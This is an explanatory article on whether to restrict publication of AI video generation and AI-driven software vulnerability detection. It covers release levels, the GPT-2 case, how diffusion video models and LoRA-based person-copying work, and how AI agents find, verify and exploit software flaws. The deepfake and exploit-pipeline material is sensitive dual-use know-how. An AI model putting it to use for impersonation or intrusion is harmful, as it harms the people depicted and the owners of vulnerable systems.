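# Publication limits for AI video generation and automated software vulnerability detection

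## What are these two capabilities, and what would limiting publication mean?

AI video generation uses a trained model to make or alter video, starting from a written description, a photograph or existing footage. Automated vulnerability detection uses a program to search other software for flaws, and that program is increasingly an AI model that reads and runs code much as a human tester would. Both are dual-use, meaning people can use them for good or bad ends without modifying them. Since 2018, researchers and companies have argued over how much of this work to publish, including papers, code, trained models and, for vulnerability detection, the flaws found.

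Synthetic video is video that AI has generated or altered. A documentary maker who needs a flooded medieval street can generate one from a one-sentence description, which saves a lot of money and harms nobody. Someone with a few photographs of a real woman can use similar technology to make a pornographic clip of her. Such a clip is a deepfake, meaning synthetic video, image or audio that depicts a real person doing or saying something they did not. In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff (2019) mentions fake pornography meant to intimidate journalists and faked recordings of chief executives used for fraud.

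A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software should prevent, such as logging in without the password. An exploit is a working program or input that uses the flaw, and a patch is a change to the software that removes it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about or has had no time to fix. The name refers to the zero days that defenders have had to prepare (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*).

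A company uses an AI bug-finder well when it runs the tool over its own code before release and patches the flaws it finds. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) describes a harmful use from May 2026. A criminal group used AI to write an exploit that bypassed two-factor authentication, the second login check after the password, in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems. It was the first confirmed case of its kind. The group planned to attack many targets at once, but errors in its own implementation probably hindered the attack. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, which was then patched.

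### Degrees of publication

Any proposal to limit publication of such work rests on the idea of an information hazard. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines this as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He calls the risk a data hazard when the information is specific, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. He calls it an idea hazard when a general idea is enough for a capable reader to work out the details. Sometimes a demonstration that something is possible is enough. Drawing attention to information that is already public can also make it more dangerous, because an adversary has countless ways of doing harm and must search for the effective ones. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. He also warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, since an adversary who notices the secrecy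 may conclude that the information is valuable.

So leaving out the code doesn't eliminate the risk, and researchers have to decide how much to withhold. Brundage and colleagues write that "openness is not a binary variable." They say that the less a researcher shares, the more skill and computing power others generally need to rebuild the capability. That lowers the risk of misuse, but it also makes the capability harder for legitimate users to rebuild.

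Hagendorff divides the range into eight levels. The table applies them to two invented but typical pieces of work. One is a face-animation method, which makes a face in existing footage copy the expressions of someone at a webcam. The other is a bug-finding agent, an AI model that uses tools to read a program, run it and try inputs without a person directing each step.

| Level | Face-animation method | Bug-finding agent |
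|---|---|---|
| Idea | The suggestion that one person's expressions could drive another person's face | The suggestion that a language model could look for flaws unaided |
| Concept paper | A rough outline with a few sample clips | A rough outline with a count of the flaws found |
| Pseudocode | The steps in a form no computer can run: track both faces, transfer the expression, redraw the mouth | The steps in the same form: read the code, guess at a flaw, test the guess |
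| Detailed paper | A full account of the design, the training and the measured quality | A full account of the instructions, the tools and the test results |
| Training data | The collection of face videos | A collection of old vulnerabilities with their patches |
| Trained model | The network's weights, the numbers it learned in training | The weights of a language model with extra training in security |
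| Source code | The program that turns two videos into a third | The program that connects the model to its tools and runs the search |
| Finished product | An app with an upload button | A service that takes in a program and returns a list of flaws |

Projects have differed in how much they release. The group behind Face2Face, a face-animation method, published papers but not its code. The makers of Pluribus, an AI system that beat professional poker players, released only pseudocode because they judged that the full program could hurt the poker community and online poker companies. The most complete release was FakeApp, a finished product with which, in Hagendorff's words, "anyone can create DeepFakes".

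The order of the levels is open to dispute. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give a similar list but put code before datasets and trained networks, whereas Hagendorff puts it after them. The right order seems to depend on what the outsider lacks. If a face-animation network took months of expensive training and the program around it is short, the outsider most needs the weights. By contrast, if a bug-finding agent runs on a language model that anybody can rent, the agent's source code could be nearly all that is missing. Hagendorff also lists conditions that apply across his levels, including the cost of the hardware and whether the code comes with its hyperparameters, the settings that a developer picks before training. Brundage and colleagues note that many groups publish code without the hyperparameters that make it work properly. This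 still counts as releasing the source code, though an outsider may get little use from it.

A developer can also let people use a model without handing it over. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sets out six degrees of access:

- fully closed, where nobody outside the organisation can use the system;
- staged release, in which the developer publishes in steps while watching for misuse;
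- hosted access, usually through a website;
- access through a programming interface, which lets other software send requests to the model;
- downloadable;
- fully open.

"Open weights" usually means that anyone can download a trained model's parameters, run them and modify them. A fully open system includes the training data and other components as well. Developers can also limit use to vetted people, as some now do with their strongest models for security work.

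A developer loses the most control when it makes a model's weights downloadable. A company that hosts a model can track its users, limit their requests and revoke their access. Once the weights are public, users can remove the safety filters, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Weights are also hard to keep private. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, intending to publish the weights later, but according to Solaiman they leaked after 12 days.

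### A method, a model or a single finding

"Restricting publication" can refer to three decisions that are often conflated but have different consequences. A laboratory can withhold a research method, such as a new way of animating faces or of guiding a model through unfamiliar code. It can publish the method but withhold the trained model, so that anyone else who wants the capability has to pay to train their own. Or it can publish both and withhold a single result, such as a vulnerability in a particular program. Hagendorff draws part of this distinction when he separates knowledge of techniques from the information that an application produces.

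Security researchers have long limited what they publish about individual vulnerabilities. Under coordinated disclosure, the person who discovers a vulnerability tells the software's maker privately first and the public later, usually after a set number of days. Researchers also often publish a proof of concept instead of a fully working exploit. Google followed this pattern in the 2026 case. It described the attack publicly, but HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* reports that it withheld the name of the affected tool. Such secrecy is narrow, and it can end once users have installed the patch, because the finding then loses most of its value to an attacker.

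Methods and models do not become outdated in that way. A technique for finding flaws remains useful after any one flaw is fixed, and there is no vendor to warn before publishing a face-animation paper. Hagendorff argues that for some machine learning knowledge there may be no patch to wait for. Shevlane and Dafoe caution AI researchers against applying to their own field the conclusions of debates about software flaws, where a fix often takes only weeks and reaches users automatically.

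The two capabilities also differ in what their outputs reveal. A forger learns very little from a sample clip in a video synthesis paper except that such a clip can be made. A single output from a bug-finding agent may be enough to break into every computer that runs the unpatched program. A laboratory could therefore be right to publish its video samples but withhold the model that made them, and to publish its bug-finding model but withhold the list of vulnerabilities it found.

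### Where the debate came from

Brundage and colleagues raised this question with AI researchers in a February 2018 report, which grew out of a workshop at the University of Oxford a year earlier. Its 26 authors came from universities, policy institutes and companies. Among other things, they proposed studying pre-publication risk assessment, which meant working out what would happen if a capability became widely available and deciding on that basis whether, and how fully, to publish it. They named digital security work as a candidate and suggested that some offensive security research that uses AI might be shared only with trusted organisations, which could use it to find vulnerabilities.

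Their example of a capability that might be too risky to publish in full was voice synthesis that imitates a chosen speaker, which the company Lyrebird was then reportedly about to offer as a service. Criminals could use it for automated, personally targeted phishing, and propagandists could use it for disinformation. They still saw some value in openness here, because security testers could use the same voices to probe an organisation's defences with its permission. They were generally cautious about limiting publication, because openness lets researchers build on one another's work and because they worried that companies would cite misuse when the real motive was competition. They left open whether it was too early for risk assessment, since the field's systems did not yet run much that was critical.

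In February 2019 OpenAI, then a small laboratory, limited its release of GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam among the possible abuses. The company published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the dataset, the training code and the large model's weights. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security.

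OpenAI then released the model in stages, starting with a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019). It spread the releases over nine months to study each size before releasing the next, and to give the public time to become more sceptical of what it read. During that time, four university research groups worked with OpenAI on misuse, detection and bias. Some AI researchers saw OpenAI's approach as a smart precaution and others saw it as a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

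OpenAI had conceded from the start that others could reproduce the model, but it hoped that few would at first and that this would allow time for discussion. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released the weights of theirs that month. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues report that neither student had worked on language models before, that training took about $50,000 of cloud computing, and that their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored much like the original on most test datasets. They argued that if two beginners could do this, so could an overwhelming number of others, and that defenders needed large models to counter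 machine-written text. Gokaslan also objected, in an interview with Shevlane and Dafoe, that security researchers often delay disclosing a software flaw by only about a month.

The replication is good evidence that the delay could not last, but the students had help. They adapted the published code of Grover, a similar model, and Google supplied the computing. GPT-2 was easy to copy in large part because other people had shared their work. The students also had to rebuild the training data by collecting web pages linked from Reddit. In early 2023 that collection, OpenWebText, was the most downloaded of some 20,000 datasets on the AI-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). Gokaslan attributed its popularity to the fact that OpenAI had never released its own dataset or training code, which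 were missing even from the "full" release of November 2019.

It is harder to say whether the staging prevented any harm. In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, but it had mostly been watching public forums, where Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that sophisticated criminals and states are difficult to observe. The GPT-2 case suggests that a head start lasted about six months in 2019, from announcement to public copy, but we can't tell from it what people would have done with the model if they had had it in February. Developers did follow the precedent, and Solaiman finds that they restricted access to language models more often in the years that followed.

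At the end of 2019, just after the GPT-2 episode, Hagendorff included both video synthesis and software vulnerability detection in a list of machine learning work that people can easily misuse. He also proposed criteria for judging when to limit what researchers share, such as the size of the possible harm and the skill needed to cause it. He gives synthetic media its own section, in which he finds it "astounding" how unquestioningly researchers had published advances in fake video. But he includes vulnerability detection in a list of further sensitive fields, citing Brundage and colleagues, and makes no separate argument for restricting it.

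## How does AI generate realistic video?

The fakes Hagendorff had in mind in 2019 were mostly real recordings in which a program had altered a face. Current models can generate the whole scene, including the speaker, the room and the sound, from a sentence or a single photograph. People still use both approaches.

### Altering a face

The face animation described earlier, in which one person's expressions drive another person's face, is usually called face reenactment. Face2Face did this in 2016 by fitting a three-dimensional face model to two people, an actor at a webcam and the target in existing footage. The model represents any face as a list of numbers, some for its shape and some for its current expression. In every frame, the program replaced the target's expression numbers with the actor's, redrew the face and pasted it back into the footage. It filled in the inside of the mouth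 by searching the target's footage for a similar mouth shape. In the edited video, the target's features, hair and surroundings stayed the same, but their mouth moved as the actor's did.

Face swapping works the other way round, keeping the movements in the footage and replacing the face. Early deepfake programs used an encoder, a network that compresses a picture of a face into a short code, and two decoders, which rebuild a picture from the code. The user trained the encoder on pictures of both people and each decoder on pictures of only one. The code therefore mainly captured what varies from picture to picture, such as pose and lighting, while each decoder supplied one person's features. To put Bob's face on Alice's body, the user encoded each frame of Alice and ran the code through Bob's decoder. This usually took hundreds of pictures and new training for every pair of people. Later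 programs use a network already trained on many people, so they need only one photo of the new face.

Some of these fakes are much easier to spot than others. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed volunteers muted five-second clips from several collections. In the CelebDF++ collection, the volunteers recognized 94% of the clips from LivePortrait, a reenactment method, as fake, but only 43% of those from InSwapper, a face-swapping program. Each figure is based on only about 50 answers, and in another collection they recognized 77% of the LivePortrait clips. Still, it makes sense that face swaps would be harder to spot, because they keep the real head movements and everything outside the face.

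### Compressing the video

A model that generates the whole scene has to produce far more than a face. Five seconds of video at 24 frames per second is 120 frames, which at 1280 by 720 pixels each contain about 111 million pixels in total. Each pixel has three colour values. Processing all of these values directly would take too much computation, so developers first train a compressor called a variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns a video into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and its decoder turns the latent back into frames.

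*Wan* (2025), the technical report on a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a typical compressor. It shrinks a video 4 times in time and 8 times in each of height and width, and it stores 16 numbers at every position that remains. The sums for the five-second clip are:

- 120 ÷ 4 = 30 steps in time
- 1280 ÷ 8 = 160 positions across
- 720 ÷ 8 = 90 positions down
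- 30 × 160 × 90 = 432,000 latent positions

With 16 numbers each, the latent holds about 6.9 million numbers, one forty-eighth of the original 332 million colour values. The generating network then groups the positions into patches of 2 by 2 and treats each patch as one token, its basic unit of work. That leaves 108,000 tokens. (Wan's compressor gives the first frame a time step of its own, so that it can also handle still images. A clip of 121 frames would therefore come to 111,600 tokens.)

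### Learning to remove noise

Developers train the generating network by mixing random noise into the latent of a real clip and having the network predict the added noise. Early video models used a U-Net, a network design from image processing. After OpenAI presented its video model Sora in 2024, most developers moved to transformers, the design behind language models (*Improving Joint Audio-Video Generation with Cross-Modal Context Learning*, 2026). In a transformer, a mechanism called attention lets each token use information from every other token, which helps keep a jacket the same colour from the first frame to the last.

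The usual recipe is flow matching. In its common straight-line form, the noisy sample is

x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·e

Here x_0 is the latent of the real clip, e is a block of random numbers of the same size, and t is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the amount of noise. At t = 0 the sample x_t is the clean clip, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network has to predict the difference between the noise and the clip, and training makes its average squared error as small as possible:

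loss = E ‖ v_θ(x_t, t, c) − (e − x_0) ‖²

The term v_θ(x_t, t, c) is the network's prediction, given the noisy sample x_t, the noise level t and a caption c. θ stands for the network's parameters, which training adjusts. The double bars with the small 2 mean squaring the error in every number of the latent and adding up the squares. E means the average over many clips, captions, blocks of noise and values of t. *JavisDiT++* (2026), a paper on generating video and sound together, uses the same formula but writes x_1 for the noise. *Wan* swaps the labels, so that x_0 is the noise and x_1 the clip, which reverses the sign of the target but changes nothing else.

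If one number in the latent has a true value of 2, the noise is −1 and t is 0.25, the network receives 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−1) = 1.25. The correct output is −1 − 2 = −3. That output is enough to recover the original number, because 1.25 − 0.25 × (−3) = 2.

To make a new clip, the program starts from pure noise and moves a small step at a time against the network's prediction. With a step of size Δ, the rule is

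x_(t−Δ) = x_t − Δ·v_θ(x_t, t, c)

until t reaches 0. One large step would be enough if the prediction were perfect, but pure noise is compatible with every clip that fits the caption. The answer with the smallest squared error is an average of all of them, which would look like a blur. A small step towards that average settles a little of the layout and rules out some of the possibilities, so the next prediction can be sharper. Developers often use dozens of steps, though they can train a model to manage with fewer. Pika-H3-Flex, an open-weight model from October 2026, needs six, according to gen-ai.news' *Pika-Labs releases Pika-H3-Flex open weights on Hugging Face* (2026).

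### Steering the picture and adding sound

A language model turns the user's written description into a list of numbers, which the video network consults in each of its layers. On its own this steers the result rather weakly, so most developers strengthen it with classifier-free guidance. During training they leave the caption blank for a share of the clips, and the same network learns to predict both with a caption and without one. When generating, the program runs the network both ways and exaggerates the difference:

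v̂ = v_θ(x_t, t, ∅) + w·[v_θ(x_t, t, c) − v_θ(x_t, t, ∅)]

The symbol ∅ stands for the blank caption, v̂ is the prediction the program uses for its next step, and w is the guidance scale, which the user or developer picks. At w = 1 the formula gives the ordinary prediction with the caption. If the network predicts 0.2 for one of its output numbers without the caption and 0.5 with it, a scale of 5 gives 0.2 + 5 × 0.3 = 1.7. A higher scale makes the clip follow the caption more closely, but too high a scale tends to produce garish, unnatural pictures. Guidance also roughly doubles the computation, since the network runs twice at every step.

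Users can also guide the model with pictures. In image-to-video generation, the user supplies the first frame, which the program encodes and gives to the network alongside the noise. The network then generates the rest of the video. Other models use pictures as references for a person, an object or a style rather than as the first frame.

*Vorch-Human* (2026) describes how the large open video models either produced no sound or left speech and sound effects to a separate model, which then had to match them to the picture. HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues (2026), in *LTX-2*, argue that generating picture and sound one after the other can't work well in either order, because lip movements depend on the speech but the echo depends on the room. Their open-weight model, from the company Lightricks, generates picture and sound together by removing noise from both at the same time. It has 14 billion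 parameters for video and 5 billion for audio, with a separate compressor for each. Each audio token covers about a twenty-fifth of a second. Attention between the video and audio parts uses only position in time, which helps the model match an impact with its sound.

Once the noise is gone, the video decoder turns the latent into frames. The audio decoder produces a spectrogram, a chart of how loud each pitch is over time, and another network converts the spectrogram into a sound wave.

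### What a clip costs

Attention compares each token with every other, so 108,000 tokens make nearly 12 billion pairs in each attention layer. *Wan* gives the cost of the transformer as

L·(α·b·s·h² + β·b·s²·h)

where L is the number of layers, b the number of clips that the network processes at once, s the number of tokens per clip and h the width of the network, meaning how many numbers represent each token. The constants α and β depend on the design. Only the second term, for attention, contains s squared. A ten-second clip has twice as many tokens as a five-second one and needs four times the attention work. Doubling both height and width instead gives four times the tokens and sixteen times the attention work. At a million tokens, attention can take up to 95% of the training time.

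Training also needs a lot of memory, because the computer has to keep intermediate results in order to adjust the parameters. Alibaba's team estimates that its 14-billion-parameter model needs more than 8 terabytes for a single sample of a million tokens. Memory grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so the five-second clip would take upwards of 860 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of six Nvidia H200 processors. The team trained on billions of images and videos. It reduced the computing resources needed by starting with small still images, then moving to five-second clips at low resolution and raising the resolution in stages.

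Running a finished model takes far fewer computing resources than training one, since the computer can discard intermediate results as it goes. Shykula and colleagues generated each of their five-second clips on a single H200. The open models took about 33 minutes (Wan 2.2), 12 minutes (HunyuanVideo 1.5) and 3 minutes (a version of LTX 2.3 that its developer had sped up). The smallest model in *Wan*, with 1.3 billion parameters, needs only 8.19 gigabytes of memory, which many home graphics cards have. Someone who could never pay for the training can therefore run the finished model if someone publishes the weights.

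### Copying a particular person

A general video model has already learned how skin reflects light and how a jaw moves in speech. To imitate a particular person, it needs only the details that distinguish that person from others, which a few dozen photographs or short clips can often supply.

The common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A network's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. Instead of retraining a whole matrix W, the user freezes it and trains a small correction B·A, where B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. The network then uses W + B·A. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it holds 25 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they hold 80,000 numbers each, so the user trains 160,000 numbers, or 0.64% as many. Training this smaller set takes less memory and fewer examples. The correction is also easy to share as a separate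 file, which anyone with the same base model can load.

A model that accepts images can generate a video of a specific person from one photograph. It doesn't have to be trained on the person's face, because the photo supplies the opening frame and the model only has to keep the face consistent. The model still has to fill in whatever the photo doesn't show, such as the person's profile, teeth or way of walking, and a relative might notice errors that a stranger may miss. More reference material leaves less to fill in. *Seedance 2.0* (2026), a report on a closed model from TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, describes good results in reproducing a subject's appearance and voice, with more errors when several people share a scene.

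A company that hosts such a model can refuse a photo of a politician or a request for a sexual clip, but it can't do so once people have the weights. Shykula and colleagues encountered this difference when they wanted clips of people speaking at podiums and in press rooms for their test. Most of their real examples came from a collection featuring politicians and other public figures. They rented four commercial models through a platform, but because of the platform's terms, they didn't use those models for the podium and press room scenes. They generated these scenes with the three open models on their own processors.

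Fine-tuning raises the same problem. *Wan* describes filtering sexual and other inappropriate material out of the training data, but a user with the weights can train the model further on whatever they like. Developers often advertise this freedom, which has legitimate uses. A studio, for example, may want a model trained on its own characters. According to gen-ai.news' *LTX-2.5* (2026), Lightricks offers the weights of its September 2026 model for fine-tuning, and the model can also edit real footage.

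### Open and closed models

Closed models have generally looked better, but the gap is small and may be closing. The firm Artificial Analysis shows people two clips without naming the models and asks which they prefer, then uses the votes to score the models with Elo, a rating system from chess. Shykula and colleagues list August 2026 scores of 1,185 to 1,221 for four closed models and 1,016 to 1,120 for three open ones. On the usual Elo scale, people would choose the top closed model's clip over the top open model's about 64% of the time.

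By November, an open-weight model was in the top three for quality, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). Later that month, the Chinese start-up Sand.ai launched MAGI-2, a model with 480 billion parameters. It took first place in Artificial Analysis's image-to-video ranking, as 量子位 reported in *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026). A 30-second clip costs 15 yuan, about a tenth of the price of comparable closed models. Sand.ai said it would release the weights as soon as possible. Few people could run a model that large at home, but a small company could rent the hardware.

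| Model | Date | Weights | What it produces | References it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | February 2026 | Closed | 4 to 15 seconds at up to 720p, with sound | 9 images, 3 videos and 3 sound clips |
| Pika-H3-Flex | October 2026 | Open | Up to 768p on the user's own machine, with sound | 12 items |
| MAGI-2 | November 2026 | Promised | 30 seconds at 1080p, with sound | 20 items |

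### Can people tell the difference?

Several experiments have asked people to label clips as real or generated. In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues showed American adults 18 silent clips of everyday scenes (*Sure Enough to Share?*, 2026). In January 2026, the company Runway tested its own model by giving it the first frame of a real video and generating each clip only once (*The Turing Reel*). Shykula and colleagues used clips of one person speaking. In all three experiments, half of the clips were real, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

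| Experiment | Participants | Models | Correct on generated clips | Correct on real clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | 973 US adults | Sora 2, Veo 3, Midjourney | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| Runway | 1,043 people | Gen-4.5 | 56.1% | 58.0% |
| Shykula and colleagues | About 118 people, mostly students at technical universities | Seven models from 2025 and 2026 | 52.6% | 76.0% |

People do slightly better than chance. Runway stresses that only 9.5% of its participants got at least 15 of 20 clips right. But only about 2% would have done so by guessing, so some participants evidently could see a difference. Participants did better with faces, hands and human actions (58% to 65%) than with animals and architecture (45% to 47%), which is mildly reassuring about deepfakes.

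Viewers in *DF26* could detect some differences between generated and real video, calling 52.6% of the generated clips fake but only 24.0% of the real ones. The paper's full title includes the words "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", which overstates this average result but does fit one model, LTX 2.3. When that model started from a frame of real footage, viewers called its clips fake 25.2% of the time, about the same rate as for real recordings, although automated detectors caught the same clips comparatively easily. At the other extreme, viewers caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, which had the highest Elo score of the seven models. People may prefer a clip because it is attractive, even if it looks artificial.

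A lower ranking therefore doesn't make open models less useful to a forger. Based on Shykula and colleagues' counts for each model, viewers caught about 65% of the clips from closed models but only 47% of those that open models had made from text alone. In *SynthForensics* (2026), participants flagged between 31% and 45% of open models' clips of people as fake. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern for wars, disasters and other emergencies. Reviewers caught 68.6% of the clips from open models and 52.9% of those from closed ones, and only 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0. The subject may explain the difference, since a person talking to a camera hardly moves, while a flood or a fleeing crowd gives a weaker model many more chances to make a mistake.

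It also isn't clear whether a text prompt or a real photo makes the more convincing fake. Two of the three open models in *DF26* fooled more people when they started from a real frame. But in *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged 36 clips and got only 43% of the fakes made from text right, compared with about 60% of all clips, according to Xue and colleagues.

Fakes seem to have become harder to recognise. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people labelled 75.3% of clips correctly, but many of the fakes were partial edits or came from earlier models, so that figure can't be compared directly with results for newer models. Shykula and colleagues offer a fairer comparison because the same volunteers also judged two collections of mostly older-style face fakes, catching 74.5% and 69.8% of them.

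Experiments could overstate how well people spot synthetic video in daily life. In *Real or Synthetic?* (2026), 36 observers compared two clips at a time and reliably picked out the synthetic one, but someone scrolling through a feed has nothing to compare a clip with and may not be looking for fakes at all. On the other hand, Xue and colleagues and Shykula and colleagues both removed the sound, which also removed clues such as a voice that doesn't match the lips.

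People vary widely in ability and are poor judges of their own. In the study by Xue and colleagues, the best quarter of participants got 82% of the clips right and were on average 67% sure of their answers. The worst quarter got 45% right, slightly worse than guessing, and were on average 62% sure.

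## How does AI find software vulnerabilities?

A computer can often check whether a suspected vulnerability is real by running the program, whereas a synthetic video works if it looks right to the viewer. Security researchers built automatic methods for finding vulnerabilities this way long before language models existed, and AI agents now use many of the same tools.

Many serious vulnerabilities are mistakes in how a program uses memory. Suppose a program sets aside enough memory for a 64-letter name but copies in whatever the user types without checking the length. A 200-letter name will run past the end and overwrite whatever is stored next to it. Often the program crashes, but an attacker who controls what gets written there can sometimes take over the program. Most operating systems and web browsers consist largely of C and C++ code, and these languages leave such length checks to the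 programmer.

### Fuzzing, symbolic execution and static analysis

Fuzzing means feeding a program altered inputs until it crashes. In 1990 Barton Miller and two colleagues at the University of Wisconsin reported that random characters could crash a quarter to a third of the standard utilities on the Unix systems they tried. A modern fuzzer starts from valid files, changes a few bytes at a time and runs the program on each result, often thousands of times a second. Most also record which parts of the code each input reaches, then make further changes to the inputs that reach new parts.

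Fuzzers do badly when only a rare input gets past a check in the program. For example, a program might continue only if 3x + 7 = 1000, where x is a 32-bit number from the input file. Only one value in about 4.3 billion works. All the others fail at the same point, so the fuzzer can't detect when a guess is close. At 1,000 random tries a second, it would need about 50 days on average to find the right value.

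Symbolic execution solves this case almost at once. The tool treats x as an unknown instead of running the program on a particular value. It collects the conditions along one path through the code and passes them to an equation solver, which returns x = 331. The number of paths limits this method, because it doubles with each independent yes-or-no decision in the code, so 40 decisions give 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, paths. Solvers also fail on some conditions, such as those that would require reversing a cryptographic function.

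Static analysis examines code without running it. A tool might look for places where a program copies outside data into memory without first checking its length. This can cover code that no test input reaches, but the tool has to approximate because no general method can predict what every program will do. A tool that reports every doubtful case raises so many false alarms that the real flaws are hard to spot, but one that reports only the clear cases misses flaws.

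Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, found a flaw that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a library that most large video services use to decode files. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) explains that FFmpeg numbers the slices that make up each video frame, but also uses one very large number to mean "no slice". Ordinary frames have only a handful of slices, so a real slice gets that number only in a frame that someone has built for the purpose. Random changes to normal video will practically never produce such a frame, but a reader who understands the code can notice the double meaning without one. Anthropic thinks the flaw would be hard to exploit.

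### DARPA's two contests

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, has twice paid teams to automate the whole process, from finding flaws to patching them. In the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016, seven machines competed without human help. Each had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, prove them by attacking its rivals' copies, and repair its own. Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, combined fuzzing with symbolic execution and won the $2 million first prize. The contest programs ran on a stripped-down operating system, which made them much easier to analyse than ordinary software. Mayhem then finished last in the DEF CON conference's hacking tournament for human teams.

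The AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, used real open-source projects into which the organisers had inserted flaws. Teams were allowed to use commercial language models, which they combined with fuzzers and other older tools. In the final, the seven systems together found 54 of the inserted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not inserted. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. The $4 million first prize went to Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities.

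### From reading code to writing a patch

A language model is trained on huge amounts of code, comments and descriptions of past flaws, so it can often compare what a piece of code does with what its programmer probably meant. In 2026 systems, many copies of the model work as agents in a series of stages, and each stage passes its results to the next.

Large programs have too much code for agents to study closely in full, so Anthropic's team asks the model to rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet might get a 5. Each agent then starts on a different file, because hundreds of agents might otherwise find the same flaw.

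**Forming a hypothesis.** The agent reads its file and looks for an assumption that might not hold. Heelan, in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, gives an example from the Linux kernel's code for sharing files over a network. The programmer seems to have assumed that after the code discarded a user's record, a login function would create a new one or nothing would use the old one. Neither was always true. To find this flaw, a model has to work out how the program could get into that state and notice that some paths through the login function don't create a new record. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 found a previously unknown flaw in the same code, although Heelan had given it no tools, so it could only read the code.

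**Reproducing the fault.** An agent with tools can run the program in an isolated environment and test its guess. If nothing happens, it can add debugging output, revise the guess and try again. It can also build the older tools for itself. The security firm Trail of Bits, which came second in DARPA's 2025 contest, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber to look for a dangerous class of flaw in zlib, a compression library. Many people had already reviewed zlib's code, so reading it again would probably have turned up little. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) says the model built fuzzing tools instead, without being told to. Engineers set the objectives and refined the prompts. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports the firm's estimate that the same work would have taken people at least several weeks.

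**Judging whether a flaw can be exploited.** Many real flaws only crash a program, and modern operating systems have protections that stop many others from doing worse. *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes agents that test each flaw against these protections by trying to write a working exploit. A working exploit gives maintainers strong evidence that they should fix a flaw quickly. But attackers could use it too, so a defensive pipeline that includes this stage accumulates code that would be dangerous in their hands.

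Anthropic's team adds a final agent that discards flaws too obscure to matter, and human experts then check the most severe reports. Across 198 reports, the experts' severity rating matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and was within one level in 98%.

**Writing a patch.** The agent proposes a change to the code. A program can partly check the patch by confirming that the input that caused the crash no longer does so and that the software still passes its other tests. A patch can pass both checks and still fix only a symptom of the bug, which is one reason people review patches before they go to the maintainers.

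### Why automatic checking matters so much

Language models can produce plausible but false reports, which can waste hours of a maintainer's time. A tool called AddressSanitizer largely removes this problem for memory faults. It monitors memory use while a program runs and stops the program at the first invalid access. An agent has to supply an input that triggers the tool, so it can't present a guess as a memory fault. Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 flaws Anthropic sent to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, were real. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found them with this kind of check.

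With a reliable check, even a model that usually fails can be useful. If each run has a probability p of finding a particular flaw, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs finds it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p, the chance that a single run finds the vulnerability, is one in a thousand, then 1,000 runs have a 63% chance of finding it at least once, and 3,000 runs have about a 95% chance. Because the check picks out the correct report, nobody has to read through the false reports from all the other runs, and the user mostly has to pay for computing.

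The same checks make the skill easy to train. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. The training program can score an exploit simply by testing whether it obtained a secret file from a practice machine, whereas scoring an essay takes a person or another model, whose judgement may be wrong. Old versions of programs also provide thousands of exercises, since later patches show where the flaws were.

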